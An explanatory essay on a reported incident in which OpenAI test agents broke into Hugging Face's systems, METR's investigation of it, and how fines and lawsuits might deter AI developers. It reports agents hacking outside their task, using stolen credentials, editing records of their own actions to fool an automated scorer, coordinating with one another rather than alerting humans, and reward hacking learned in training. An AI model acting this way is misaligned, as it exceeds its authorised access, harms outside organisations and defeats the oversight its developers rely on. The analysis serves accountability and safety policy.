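The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check their methods and disqualify them. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. METR found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An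 engineer at Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents expected, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. Expecting the check deterred them from doing that, but it also led them to look for a better way to cheat, which resulted in a much more serious offence.

### What the agents weighed

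The agents did consider detection, but mainly by machines. At least a fifth of those in METR's data showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. Training may explain this, because if automated graders decide a model's reward, the model has reason to learn what they detect, while a person who discovers the behaviour later cannot change the score.

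Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

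Some agents knowingly risked ending their own runs to gather information for the others. The agents organising these experiments looked for volunteers that had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One volunteer that still had plenty of time hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that already expects disqualification has little more to lose, which is again the problem of marginal deterrence.

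These agents resemble the pilot who accepts death for a goal, but they mainly sacrificed a chance of passing the test. One was reluctant to give up its remaining time, which might reflect a wish to keep running or only to keep trying to pass.

None of the examples METR published shows an agent weighing the risk that OpenAI would shut it down, retrain the model or delete the weights. But none of METR's twelve searches through about 1,300 transcripts looked for this, so we can't tell from the published record whether the agents feared shutdown or were indifferent to it.

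The rest of the evidence also has limits. METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. Even an accurate transcript may not show why an agent acted as it did.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents acted on outside systems without permission. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

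### What stopped the attack

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company closed the gap they had used and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. As at the Y-12 nuclear site, the alarm worked, but the responders underestimated the danger.

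Many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Some of these seem to have mistaken the cutoff for a technical fault. One found a service unresponsive, guessed that it was overloaded and decided to wait. Blocking access stopped these agents even though they did not understand that anyone was responding to their actions.

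OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, after a separate alert, and then ended the ExploitGym runs. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models and locked their weights, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

Stopping a model this way works regardless of the model's goals, but it does not undo what its agents have already done. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found security keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of one of OpenAI's systems.

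Ordinary safeguards might have prevented the attack. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers receive, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it is consistent with the laboratory finding that a clear instruction removes most resistance to shutdown.

Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for solving tasks by breaking into parts of their environment, and that such attempts became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A company can remove these rewards without knowing whether the model fears anything.

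### Who answered for it

OpenAI deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights. These steps prevent the model from causing further harm, but they would deter a later model only if it had information about them and was disposed to avoid the same treatment. Investigators and plaintiffs pursued OpenAI rather than the model.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

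On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order to prevent further attacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI said the suit was without merit.

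California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 known incidents. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng that draws on NBC News. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

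The company faced other consequences. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, and the New York City Council questioned AI companies' representatives at a hearing on AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

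### Deterring the company

A developer has money, customers and a reputation to lose, and its managers decide whether a risky test goes ahead. Threats can therefore deter a developer even if they cannot deter its agents, just as they may deter the organisers of a suicide attack but not the bomber. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run. A company that expected a heavy penalty for letting agents escape might have told its staff to stop the run if in doubt.

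The European Union's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose AI models to be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

Whether the fine deters companies depends on how often regulators learn of incidents. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard saves a company €50 million and creates a 15 per cent chance of a serious incident. If regulators learn of a third of such incidents and always impose the maximum fine, the expected fine is €30 million, which is less than the company saves. If they learn of every incident, the expected fine rises to €90 million, and keeping the safeguard costs less. If the California complaint is right, the public learned of only about a third of OpenAI's incidents.

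Audits can increase the chance of discovery, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires them for some AI developers. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

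California's suit includes a claim about misleading statements, so a company that announces a voluntary safeguard and does not apply it may still give prosecutors a case.

Existing penalties may not cover the most dangerous tests. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack. More general laws could fill part of this gap. California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a Turkish report on the attorney general's statement.

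### When penalties on companies fall short

An AI system could do more damage than its developer can pay for, which makes the developer judgment-proof, like the power company in Shavell's example. A cap on fines has the same effect at a much lower level of harm, since the company in the example above would pay at most €600 million however much it did. For the largest risks, regulators would have to require safeguards in advance or forbid the test.

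Competition can also make it worthwhile for a company to risk a fine. If releasing a model first is worth €5 billion and careful testing lowers the chance of being first by 20 percentage points, the testing costs the company €1 billion on average. The company would lose less by skipping the testing, even if it were sure to be fined €600 million. A rule that delays every competitor equally would remove much of this cost, because no company would lose its place by obeying. A voluntary accord does this only if each company trusts the others to keep to it, and it does not bind developers that have not signed.

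Penalties may also discourage companies from reporting incidents, much as fear of losing his licence seems to have discouraged the Germanwings co-pilot from reporting his illness. METR acknowledged that, while drafting its report, it had considered that an unwelcome report might make developers less willing to invite outside investigators. Regulators could reduce the problem by punishing concealment more heavily than promptly reported accidents.

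Compulsory investigations would depend less on a company's goodwill. METR has called for independent researchers to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder. METR's own investigation of the July attack did not cover those causes.

Finally, someone may run a model that its developer no longer controls. A thief who copies the weights may be impossible to identify, and a person who downloads an openly released model may have no assets and may not care about prison. The threat of a penalty can still make a developer guard its weights better or think harder before releasing them, but it does not affect copies that other people already have.

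The target then has to rely on its own defences. When Hugging Face shut the agents out in July, it did not know whose they were.
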